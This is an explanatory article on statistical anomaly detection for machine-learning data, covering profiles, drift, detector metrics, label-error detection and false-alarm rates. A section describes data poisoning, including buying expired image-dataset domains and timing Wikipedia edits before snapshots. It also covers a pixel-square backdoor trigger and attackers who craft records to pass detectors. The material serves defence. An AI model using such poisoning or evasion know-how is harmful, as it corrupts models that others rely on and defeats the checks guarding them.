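# Statistical anomaly detection for training data and model inputs: profiling, false alarms and adversarial examples

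## What do statistical checks on data look for?

Statistical anomaly detection summarises what normal data look like and flags whatever departs from that summary. Statisticians first used it to throw out bad measurements before computing an average, and in the 1980s security researchers proposed using it to spot intruders on computer systems. People who build machine-learning systems now use it on both the data a model learns from and the data a finished model receives.

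A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, called training data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default might train a model on 200,000 past loans. Each loan is a record with a label (repaid or defaulted) and features, the measured properties the model uses, such as age, income and the size of the loan. Once the model is in use, each new application is a model input, with the same features but no label yet. For a photograph, the features may be the brightness of each pixel, or numbers that a neural network computes from the pixels.

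Suppose the bank's loan records arrive in a monthly file, and an engineer wants to check the age column. She uses last year's files, which she assumes are clean, as reference data. From them she builds a profile, a statistical summary of normal data: ages run from 18 to 96 and average 44. Then she picks thresholds, the points at which a departure from the profile is large enough to act on. She flags any record with an age outside 18 to 100, and any monthly file whose average age differs from 44 by more than two years.

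In March the file holds 10,000 records, and 600 of them give the age as -1. All 600 fail the check on records. The file as a whole fails the other check, because the column's average drops to 41.3 even if the remaining 9,400 applicants still average 44. The cause is an update to the web form, which now writes -1 when an applicant leaves the age box empty. A model trained on that file would treat -1 as a real age, and might associate it with whatever distinguishes people who skip the question.

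Most detectors go beyond a permitted range by giving each item an anomaly score, a number that rises as the item gets stranger, and flagging items whose score passes a threshold. With either method, an item is strange only relative to the chosen features and reference data. A profile of ages doesn't help find a fault in the income column. And if last year's files had already been full of -1s, the engineer would have counted them as normal.

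### Four things a flag can mean

The -1s were errors because they did not match the applicants' ages, but a flagged value can also be correct. If a 101-year-old applies for a loan, the check flags her age, which is rare but correct. Deleting her record makes the training data slightly less representative of the people the bank serves.

Sometimes the data departs from the profile because the world has changed. If the bank opens a branch next to a university, the average customer age may drop by three years, even though every record is accurate and none is odd on its own. Engineers call this data drift, and they usually respond by updating the profile and retraining the model. The last possibility is an attack, in which somebody planted or altered the data to make the model misbehave.

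You can't tell these four apart from an anomaly score. The score is calculated from the item and the profile, so two identical records get the same score whatever their history. An age of -1 looks the same whether it came from a broken form or from a fraudster using it as a secret mark. The engineer can use the profile to estimate how often such a value appears in normal data. To conclude that an attacker was responsible, she would also need to know how often attackers and faulty software produce such values, and how common each of them is to begin with. She chose her reference data for being clean, so it can't provide any of those numbers. She has to look elsewhere, by checking the web form's change log or a signed record of where the file came from, or by phoning the applicant.

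Statistical checks can also miss wrong values that look normal. If a clerk types 34 instead of 43, a range check on ages won't catch the error, because 34 is an ordinary age.

It matters which of the four it was. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a legal commentary for Nigerian technology businesses, warns against using the word "poisoning" for poor data that nobody corrupted on purpose, because the investigation, the legal analysis and the repair all differ. The US National Security Agency (NSA) offers a rule of thumb in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise operators to watch how fast things change, since gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise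 the model.

The rule seems reasonable as a first guess, and the agencies state it only as a likelihood, but abrupt changes can be innocent. The agencies' list of causes of drift begins with a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would multiply every distance by about 1.6 between one file and the next. The list also includes a company merger, after which new patterns of data access might look like a security threat. An attacker can also work slowly. The rule may help an engineer decide whom to call first, but it does not identify the cause.

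### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on data that happen during training from those that happen after deployment.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training records so that the resulting model misbehaves. The aim may be to make the model worse at everything or to change its answers only on a few chosen cases. Some attackers can also set the labels, for instance by marking known frauds as good loans. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker does not control the labels, so a reviewer who checks them may find nothing wrong.

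Poisoning a dataset can be cheap. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. Anyone who buys one of these domains can replace the images it hosts. According to the NSA guidance, about $1,000 buys enough control for effective poisoning in many cases, and as little as $60 was enough for COYO-700M, a public collection of captioned images. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots of its text at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, so that it includes the edits before volunteers can undo them. The guidance cites an analysis in which up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to this attack.

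A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker adds a small square of white pixels to some training images so that the model learns to associate the square with a chosen label. The trained model handles ordinary pictures normally but assigns the attacker's label to any picture that contains the square. To use such a backdoor, the attacker has to alter both the training data and, later, the input, which gives a defender two chances to notice the tampering.

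An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's training. In images, the alteration is often too slight for a person to see. Researchers have used adversarial examples to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

Attackers also differ in what they know. The usual scheme, which Vassilev and colleagues follow, runs from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system and can at most send it queries, to white-box attackers, who know everything about it. When a detector is in place, the most important question is whether the attacker knows about it. An unaware attacker crafts data only to fool the model, while an adaptive attacker knows of the detector and crafts data to pass it as well. The fraudster who wants a secret mark in the bank's records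 may well pick an age of -1 if he has never heard of the range check. If he has, he will pick something like an age of 63 combined with a loan of exactly 7,316, where each value is unremarkable and only the pairing is rare.

Vassilev and colleagues count adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, but it is useful to distinguish the two because an attacker can know every parameter of a model without knowing that someone is screening its inputs. A test that its designers call "white-box" may therefore be a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the screening.

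Accidental errors are easier to catch than either kind of attacker in one respect, because a broken web form does not change its output to evade the check. A detector that catches nearly all accidental errors may therefore catch few attacks, and success against attackers who are unaware of the check is weak evidence that it will catch those who adapt to it. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly published defences against adversarial examples after testing them on fairly weak attackers, and that stronger attacks have then broken them.

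### Measuring a detector

Researchers measure a detector by running it on items they already know to be good or bad. Here is an invented result for 1,000 items, 50 of them bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate items | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of bad items that the detector flags. If it flags 40 out of 50, the rate is 80%. This rate is also called recall, the true-positive rate or, for a statistical test, power. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate items that the detector flags. If it flags 38 out of 950, the rate is 4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, which in this example is 40 out of 78, or about 51%.

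The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad. People often confuse the two because both calculations involve the same 38 false alarms. In this table, the false-alarm rate is 4%, but nearly half of the alarms are false. That proportion rises as bad items get rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

All three figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it can only make the detector flag more items, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting as half.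 A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every bad item above every legitimate item gets 1.

The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. In 40 × 912 = 36,480 of them, the bad item is above the threshold and the legitimate one below, so the bad item scores higher. In 10 × 38 = 380 pairs, the reverse is true. In the remaining 10,640 pairs, both items are on the same side of the threshold, so comparing them requires their actual scores. If the bad item scores higher in 7,220 of these, it scores higher in 43,700 pairs overall, and the AUROC is 43,700 / 47,500 = 0.92.

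A detector can have an AUROC of 0.92 even when about half of its alarms are false. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it doesn't account for how many bad items there are. It also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice, such as ones that flag most of the legitimate data.

### Who asks for such checks

Governments have begun to recommend these checks, and the European Union has written related duties into law. In the NSA guidance of May 2025, the agencies advise organisations to run anomaly detection before training to find and remove "malicious or suspicious data points". They list "statistical deviation" among the ways to detect poisoned samples, and they recommend comparing the distribution of training data with that of later data to detect drift. CISA announced the guidance in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data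 Released* (2025) and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it, but there is no penalty for ignoring the advice.

The advice assumes that poisoned records differ statistically from the others, but an adaptive attacker will try to make them similar. The agencies call the filtering of web-scale training data "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical, for now, to prescribe precise methods. They also do not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for filters.

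The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the EU AI Act's provision on data, requires training, validation and testing data for "high-risk" systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also have "the appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the system will be used. A filter that deletes everything unusual could remove errors such as entries of -1, but it could also make the data less representative by removing a 101-year-old applicant.

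A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers security. It deals with resilience to errors and faults in one paragraph and resilience to attackers in another. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to threats such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. Neither article mentions anomaly detection by name, so a provider could try to comply by other means.

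These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current dates. Articles 10 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the same law, a high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions there counts as meeting the cyber-security requirements of Article 15.

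## How does a profile of past data flag a bad batch or record?

The bank's engineer wrote two checks by hand, one for individual ages and one for the monthly average. Checking software does much the same with more columns and more statistics. The simplest checks test one value against a fixed limit. The most complex compare a whole record with thousands of earlier ones, or a record's label with a model's prediction.

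### Rules about single values

A schema is a written description of what each column may contain. For the loan file, it might specify a type (age is a whole number), a range (18 to 100) and a list of allowed values (the label is "repaid" or "defaulted"). A program then reads the file and reports every value that breaks a rule. The rules don't require past data if somebody knows the limits. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (Kramer, Restat and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from eye tracking, where a few rows include an eye position of -110 and several blanks. A range rule catches the -110, and a rule against missing values catches the blanks.

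A rule can also tie two columns together. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes an invented travel company with a program that emails discounts to customers. The program needs an email address in every record whose status is "COMPLETED", but not in others. The company's engineers use Deequ, an open-source library from Amazon, to propose rules from a sample of past bookings. The proposed rules miss this condition, and a batch with a missing address crashes the program. The engineers add the condition by hand. The next night the rules reject a batch because it contains the location "GER" and the guest category 3, which are unusual but valid. The engineers let the batch through, but its revenue figures are all identical, which the rules did not check, and this crashes another program that trains a model. Rules inferred from a sample can easily reject rare but valid values and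 miss unwritten conditions.

### Column statistics

A column can also be wrong even when every value in it is allowed. If a supplier switches from reporting monthly income to yearly income, each figure may still fall within the permitted range. So the software also computes a few summary statistics for each column in each batch.

| Statistic | A fault that would change it |
|---|---|
| Completeness (the share of values that are not missing) | An app update stops sending the field |
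| Mean | Income arrives per year instead of per month |
| Standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) | A sensor sticks and repeats one reading |
| Number of distinct values | A faulty merge drops three of the 50 US states |
| Share of the most frequent value | A form writes 999 or -1 for "unknown" |

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, describe a system of this kind at Meta, where engineers frequently retrain models on the latest data. It compares each day's statistics with those of the previous seven days, in one of two ways:

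z-score = (today's value − seven-day mean) / seven-day standard deviation

relative change = (today's value − seven-day mean) / seven-day mean

Suppose the completeness of the income column over seven days was 0.97, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97, and today it is 0.90. The seven-day mean is 0.971 and the standard deviation is 0.0064, so today's z-score is about -11. A rule set at three standard deviations raises an alarm, but a rule set at a 30% drop, which engineers at Meta used at first, does not, because completeness fell only 7% from the mean.

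The z-score isn't always the stricter rule. An optional column might have completeness of 0.05, 0.12, 0.08, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.14 over a week, then 0.06 today. That is 40% below the mean, but the z-score is only -1.1 because the column's completeness varies so much from day to day. The z-score measures how unusual today's value is, and the relative change measures the size of the difference, but neither measures the harm to the model, which depends on how much the model relies on the column.

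A limit of three standard deviations flags only 0.27% of values from a normal distribution (the bell curve) if the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation. If she estimates both from seven days of data, a healthy column with normally distributed values will cross the limit on about 4% of days, because seven values often understate the spread.

Another approach starts from the false-alarm rate that the user will accept. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), which tests its method on data from Microsoft, uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that a value lies β or more from the mean is at most (σ/β)². Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a β of about 32σ, so completeness in the first example could fall to 0.77 without an alarm. For averages and shares, which tend towards a normal distribution when a batch is large, the method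 uses that distribution instead. Then 3.3σ is enough, and the alarm comes when completeness falls to about 0.95. Chebyshev's inequality assumes less about the data but makes the check much less sensitive here. Both limits treat the estimated σ as exact.

The method also chooses which statistics to check. It damages copies of a column in 60 ways, such as blanking out values or changing units. It then adds checks one at a time, each time picking the one that catches the most new damage relative to its false-alarm risk, while keeping the total risk under the user's limit. For a table that always has one row per US state, "exactly 50 distinct values" is a good check because many kinds of damage change that count.

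Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation raised few false alarms but missed many faults when tested on 2,000 column histories from Microsoft. *Auto-Validate by-History* attributes this to using the same settings for every column. But few real incidents were on record, so the researchers simulated faults in the main test by swapping in similar-looking columns from other tables.

### Comparing whole distributions

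Two columns can have the same mean and standard deviation and still look quite different. To compare all of their values, take each number x and work out what share of the values is at or below it. Call that share F(x) in the reference data and G(x) in the new batch. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

The Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the whole area between them:

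W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

D is a share between 0 and 1. W is the smallest average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, measured in the column's units. Suppose, for simplicity, that applicants' ages follow a bell curve with mean 44 and standard deviation 15.

| Change in the new batch | D | W |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody is one year older | 0.027 | 1 year |
| 1% of the ages become 999 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

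By this textbook definition, turning 1% of the values into outliers can move D by at most 0.01, no matter how extreme they are, because the other 99% are unchanged. W, however, grows with the size of the outliers.

Shankar and colleagues report nearly the reverse. At Meta the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised many false alarms, and they explain that 1% of outliers can make its distance large even when the model is unharmed. The disagreement comes from their formula. They summarise each day's column by 99 percentile values and take the largest difference between today's percentiles and the past week's average. For a column of ages, that difference is a number of years rather than a share of the records. If slightly more than 1% of ages become 999, the 99th percentile jumps from 79 to 999, and the largest difference is about 920 years. If everybody is one year older instead, it is 1 year. Their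 version of the Wasserstein distance adds up the 99 differences, so the outliers produce a distance only about ten times as large as the one-year shift does. It was the best of the three distances they tried. That result fits the way they computed the distances, but it isn't evidence that the textbook D overreacts to a few outliers.

The textbook test can still raise an alarm over that 1% if the batches are large, because its critical value shrinks as the number of rows grows. With n rows in one sample and m in the other, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.358 × √((n + m)/(n × m)). For two batches of a million rows this critical value is 0.0019, and a distance of 0.01 is five times that. If the bank recorded ages to the day, a shift of about four weeks in everybody's age would be significant too. With 1,000 rows in each batch the critical value is 0.061, and neither change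 in the table would reach it.

A significant result means only that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. With enough rows, almost any real difference becomes significant, including many too small to affect a model. For big batches, it makes more sense to limit the distance itself. TensorFlow Data Validation allows this for categorical columns. For example, an engineer might let the share of any payment type change by at most 0.01.

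All of these comparisons check one column at a time, so they can miss a change in how columns relate to each other. Tests on whole records, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, can detect this kind of change.

### Which past to compare with

The choice of reference data can matter as much as the choice of statistic. On the day after the income column's completeness fell to 0.90, the seven-day window includes the bad day, so the mean is 0.961 and the standard deviation has quadrupled to 0.026. If completeness is 0.90 again, the z-score is only -2.4, and a rule set at three standard deviations raises no alarm even though the problem hasn't been fixed. The engineer can prevent this by leaving flagged days out of the window. But if the bank has deliberately made the income box optional, she will then get an alarm every day until she accepts the new level as normal.

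Weekly patterns cause a similar problem. Say the bank receives 10,000 applications on each weekday and 3,000 on each day of the weekend. Over seven days the mean is 8,000 and the standard deviation about 3,200. If a broken feed delivers only 3,000 applications on a Monday, the z-score is -1.6, which looks harmless. Comparing that count with earlier Mondays, all close to 10,000, makes the fault obvious.

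*Auto-Validate by-History* handles cycles and growth by subtracting an earlier value from each new one. A website whose daily row count goes from 100,000 to 103,000 and then 105,000 has no stable mean, but the daily increases of 3,000 and 2,000 may well have one. For a weekly cycle, the method subtracts the value from a week before. Holidays are harder because they come once a year and some fall on different dates each year. Shankar and colleagues keep a separate summary for each day because merging the past into one average would hide days like Black Friday, when shopping data looks abnormal for good reason.

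A fixed reference, such as last year's clean files, isn't altered by later faults, but it goes out of date. In the eye-tracking example of Kramer and colleagues, the laboratory replaces its screen, and the horizontal position of people's gaze moves from around 300 to around 1,400. The old limits are now wrong, and every new record falls outside them. A rolling window of recent data would adjust to the new screen within a week, but it would also adjust to an attacker's changes if they were gradual enough.

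### Scoring single records

Batch statistics may show that a file is bad without showing which records to remove. Computing a z-score for each value can miss even an extreme error, because the error inflates the mean and standard deviation used to calculate the score. Take nine loans, in thousands: 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 120, where the last should have been 12. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 35, so the bad loan has a z-score of 2.8 and a limit of 3 would not flag it. No value among nine could exceed that limit, because the largest possible z-score among n values is √(n − 1), which is 2.83 here.

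The modified z-score replaces the mean with the median (the middle value) and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The median here is 8. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from 8, which is 2.

modified z-score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts the result on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. The bad loan now scores 38, against a customary limit of 3.5, and every other loan scores between -1.4 and 1.4. The method can fail when many values are identical. In the first week of the income example, four of the seven completeness figures were exactly 0.97, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. Software has to set a minimum for the MAD to avoid this.

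The interquartile range (IQR) offers similar protection. It is the difference between the quartiles, the points a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted values. For the nine loans, the quartiles are 6 and 10, so the IQR is 4. The usual rule flags anything more than 1.5 × IQR below the lower quartile or above the upper one, which here means loans under 0 or over 16. On clean data that follows a bell curve, this rule flags about 0.7% of values. Many real columns, such as income, have a long upper tail, and for an exponential distribution, a standard model of such a tail, the rule flags 4.8%.

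These scores can't catch a record that is odd only in combination. A 60-year-old applicant is ordinary, and so is a credit history of three years, but the two rarely go together. The Mahalanobis distance takes such relations into account:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the record written as a list of numbers, μ is the list of column means, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each column varies and how each pair of columns varies together. Suppose age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both has d² = 2.5. An applicant who is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on age and 1.5 below it on credit history has d² = 22.5. If the data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 29% of applicants have a d² of at least 2.5, and about one in 77,000 has a d² of at least 22.5.

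The Mahalanobis distance treats normal data as a single oval cloud around the mean. If a bank lends only to students and pensioners, the mean age may be 45, and a 45-year-old applicant gets a score near zero although the bank has never had such a customer. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this mistake. Its anomaly score is the distance from the new record to the k-th nearest reference record, or the average distance to the k nearest. The engineer has to put the columns on a common scale first, or an income in thousands will outweigh an age in years. A variant called the local outlier factor compares the density of records around the new record with the density around its neighbours, so that it doesn't flag every record in a sparse region.

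A record's neighbours depend on the reference data. In the bank's March file, 600 records had an age of -1. These records stand out when the detector compares them with last year's clean files, but they may all look normal if it looks for neighbours within the March file, because each has 599 others with exactly the same age.

Density estimation turns the same intuition into a probability. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve K on each of the n reference records and averages them:

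p(x) = (1/n) × sum over i of K(x − xᵢ)

The anomaly score is −log p(x), which is high where the reference data are sparse. The engineer has to choose the width of the small curves. If they are too narrow, only near-copies of old records look normal, and if they are too wide, records in the gap between the students and the pensioners look normal too. Perplexity, a common score for text, also comes from a model's probabilities. With hundreds of columns, neither densities nor neighbour distances work well on raw data, because almost every record is far from every other.

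An isolation forest picks a column at random and splits the records in two at a random point between that column's lowest and highest values. It keeps splitting each part the same way until every record is alone or only identical records remain. Odd records tend to end up alone after few cuts, so the method can find them without measuring distance or density. Among the nine loans, the first cut has a 94% chance of separating the 120 from the rest, because most of the range from 4 to 120 is empty. The loan of 8 needs at least two cuts, one on each side.

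The algorithm builds many such trees, each from a small random sample of n records, and averages the number of cuts h that a record needs:

score = 2^(−h / c(n)), with c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

The term c(n) is the average number of cuts expected, about 10.2 for samples of 256. A record that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only 4 cuts scores 0.76. Small samples make the method fast and help when bad records form a clump, because each tree contains fewer of them.

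Engineers can also use these detectors on batches by treating each day's column statistics as one record. *Auto-Validate by-History* compared methods this way and found that the local outlier factor was among the strongest existing ones, though it performed worse than the paper's own method.

### Checking labels against a model

A record can be ordinary in every feature and still have the wrong label. An engineer can find such records by training a model on the data and looking for labels that differ from its predictions. The best-known method for this is confident learning, which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) to look for label errors in ten well-known image, text and audio datasets.

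The method needs predictions for records that the model has not learned from. One way to get them is to split the data into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every record has a prediction. For each label, the method then takes the records with that label and averages the probability the model gives it. This average is the threshold for a confident prediction. If a loan is marked "repaid" but its probability of "defaulted" reaches the threshold for "defaulted", the method counts the label as a likely error. It uses these counts to estimate the share of all labels that are wrong.

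If the estimate is 3% of the bank's 200,000 loans, the method flags the 6,000 loans with the lowest margins. A loan's margin is the probability of its given label minus the probability of the most likely alternative. A loan marked "repaid" with probabilities of 0.08 for "repaid" and 0.92 for "defaulted" has a margin of -0.84 and would be near the top of the list.

Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five online workers and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. The workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags across the ten collections, ranging from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% for AudioSet, a set of sound clips. For ImageNet, a large photo collection, they confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flags. Some false flags were unusual pictures with correct labels, such as a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane with the label "airplane".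 The workers saw only flagged items, so the study could not measure how many wrong labels the method had missed.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) could measure what share of bad labels confident learning flags, because they had reviewed all 400,000 pages of a collection of scanned documents. In its test set of 40,000 pages, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Larson and Leach ran confident learning with eleven models. Between 40% and 57% of the flags were correct, much as in the earlier study, but the flags covered only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. The most accurate model found the fewest bad labels. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found more of them, 23.5% to 38.4%, with nearly the same precision.

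A likely reason is that many of the errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 pages that the review moved out of the "letter" category, 3,253 were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labeled "letter" will classify the next memo as a letter too, so its prediction will match the wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues had already noticed that larger models reproduce systematic label errors more faithfully than small ones.

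Random or frequent errors are much easier to flag. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, including some with 20% or 60% of the labels changed at random. In the main comparison, 92% to 97% of the method's flags were correct. Five years earlier, people had confirmed only 54 of its 275 flags in CIFAR-10's original test set. Wrong labels are rare in that set, and precision falls when bad items are rare, so the gap doesn't come only from improvements to the method.

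The 2026 paper also proposes an audit of the finished model, whereas confident learning needed four further training runs in the paper's comparison. The two methods separated wrong labels from right ones about equally well on most versions of the data, with AUROCs of 0.96 to nearly 1. Confident learning did clearly better on a version with 5.2% wrong labels, at 0.98 against 0.90. Area Under the Margin finds bad labels by following the margin while a model trains. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) uses it alongside confident learning. For tables like the bank's, *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) proposes a method that learns from a dataset's traits how much weight to give each detector, because the detectors' performance varies a lot between datasets.

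Researchers now also use language models to decide which labels people should check again. For *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US court decisions, the researchers used GPT-4 to flag doubtful labels and then reread those sentences in context. This cut the number of mislabelled sentences by nearly a fifth. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked in two sets of logic exercises. Leading language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher once the answers were corrected. The paper proposes using language models to direct reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong.

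### Open-source tools in 2025 and 2026

Open-source tools already include most of the simpler checks. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025) examines the source code of seven: dbt Core, Deequ, Evidently, Great Expectations, Griffin, MobyDQ and Soda Core. Six have built-in checks for missing values, and five can test a value against a range or a list. Three (Evidently, Great Expectations and Soda Core) can test for drift between a new batch and reference data.

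Deequ was the only tool whose documentation or code described a feature as anomaly detection, and that feature uses simple rules rather than a trained model. An engineer who wants an isolation forest has to add it herself. Only Evidently looked for identical records with different labels, which is a much weaker check than confident learning.

Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Data Quality Tools*, compared three open-source tools, Deequ, Evidently and Great Expectations, with three commercial products. None of the six used a language model to check the data itself, though two of the commercial products, Informatica and Ataccama, used one to help write rules. None of the open-source tools indicated how certain a result was.

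Chen and colleagues use language models to write better rules. Their system, PrismaDV, reads the program that will use the data and turns each assumption it finds in the code into a check. In the travel company's case, it could infer from the code that completed bookings need an email address. They tested whether it could tell which errors would affect which program, using 60 programs and five datasets with deliberately introduced errors. PrismaDV beat the alternatives by more than 26 points on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. A later demonstration, *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), writes the checks in the formats of Great Expectations and Deequ, so engineers can run them in tools they already have.

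## How often are the alarms false, and what do they cost?

A check that is useful on one column can raise too many false alarms when it runs on thousands. Suppose a company tests each of a table's 20,000 columns every day for a difference from past data, at the 5% significance level. A healthy column fails this test on 5% of days, so even if every column is healthy, the engineers get about 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 false alarms a day.

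A limit of three standard deviations does better. For normally distributed statistics, it gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, or 54 false alarms a day. That rises to about 800 a day if the engineers estimate each column's mean and standard deviation from only seven days of data. For other statistics, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most one in nine, or about 2,200 false alarms a day.

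When columns are related, their alarms arrive in bunches, though these averages stay the same. If 500 columns all come from the same log of video views, one unusually busy Saturday can set off hundreds of alarms, while most other days set off hardly any.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk among the tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm a day at 5% or less, the engineers test each of the 20,000 columns at a level of 0.05 / 20,000, or 0.00025%. For a normally distributed statistic, this raises the limit from 1.96 standard deviations to 4.7. The 5% bound holds however closely the columns are related.

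A higher limit makes the check miss more faults. If a fault shifts a column's statistic by three standard deviations, the check catches it 85% of the time with a limit of 1.96 but only 4% of the time with a limit of 4.7.

*Auto-Validate by-History* applies the same logic by keeping the total risk of a false alarm from a column's checks under the user's limit. But the limit applies to each column separately, so with a limit of 0.1%, a table of 20,000 columns could still produce 20 false alarms a day.

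The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, rather than the chance of having any. The program sorts the columns by p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. It then finds the largest rank k at which

p-value ≤ (k / number of tests) × accepted share of false alarms

and flags every column up to that rank. If 100 of the 20,000 columns are badly broken and the engineers accept a share of 10%, the procedure flags about 111 columns, of which 11 are healthy. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related only in certain ways.

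Both corrections need very small p-values, and some tests can't produce them. A test that estimates p-values by reshuffling the data 100 times can't return a p-value below about 1%. To reach the Bonferroni level in this example, it would need about 400,000 reshuffles per column.

A correction also doesn't help if nobody knows the error rate of the original limit. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, sorts a column's values into bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the reference data. By custom, an index above 0.2 counts as drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this limit on a standard table of personal incomes, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data so that there was no drift. Batches of 50 rows produced false alarms on all 30 days. The average fell to 12 days with 150 rows and 1.6 days with 200, and there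 were no false alarms with 300. Singh used ten bins, so a batch of 50 has about five rows in each, and chance alone changes the shares a lot.

In the same simulation, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised alarms on fewer than one day in 30. Even a single test at the 5% level should raise false alarms on an average of 1.5 days in 30, so that result may be a poor guide to real monitoring.

### When bad batches are rare

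An engineer who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. The answer depends on the prevalence, the share of batches that are bad:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose that one batch in 1,000 is bad, and that a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 batches, the check flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 90 out of 5,085, or 1.8%. Catching more of the bad batches would hardly help, because a check that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 2.0%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as these figures for a detection rate of 90% show.

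| Share of batches that are bad | Precision at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |

Ignoring prevalence is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the argument to computer security, crediting the underlying idea to earlier articles by Matthews. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions in that time, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls only to 58%. But with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

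These were assumptions, because Axelsson had no good data on how often intrusions happen. He then looked at published tests of real detectors, in which the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his example required.

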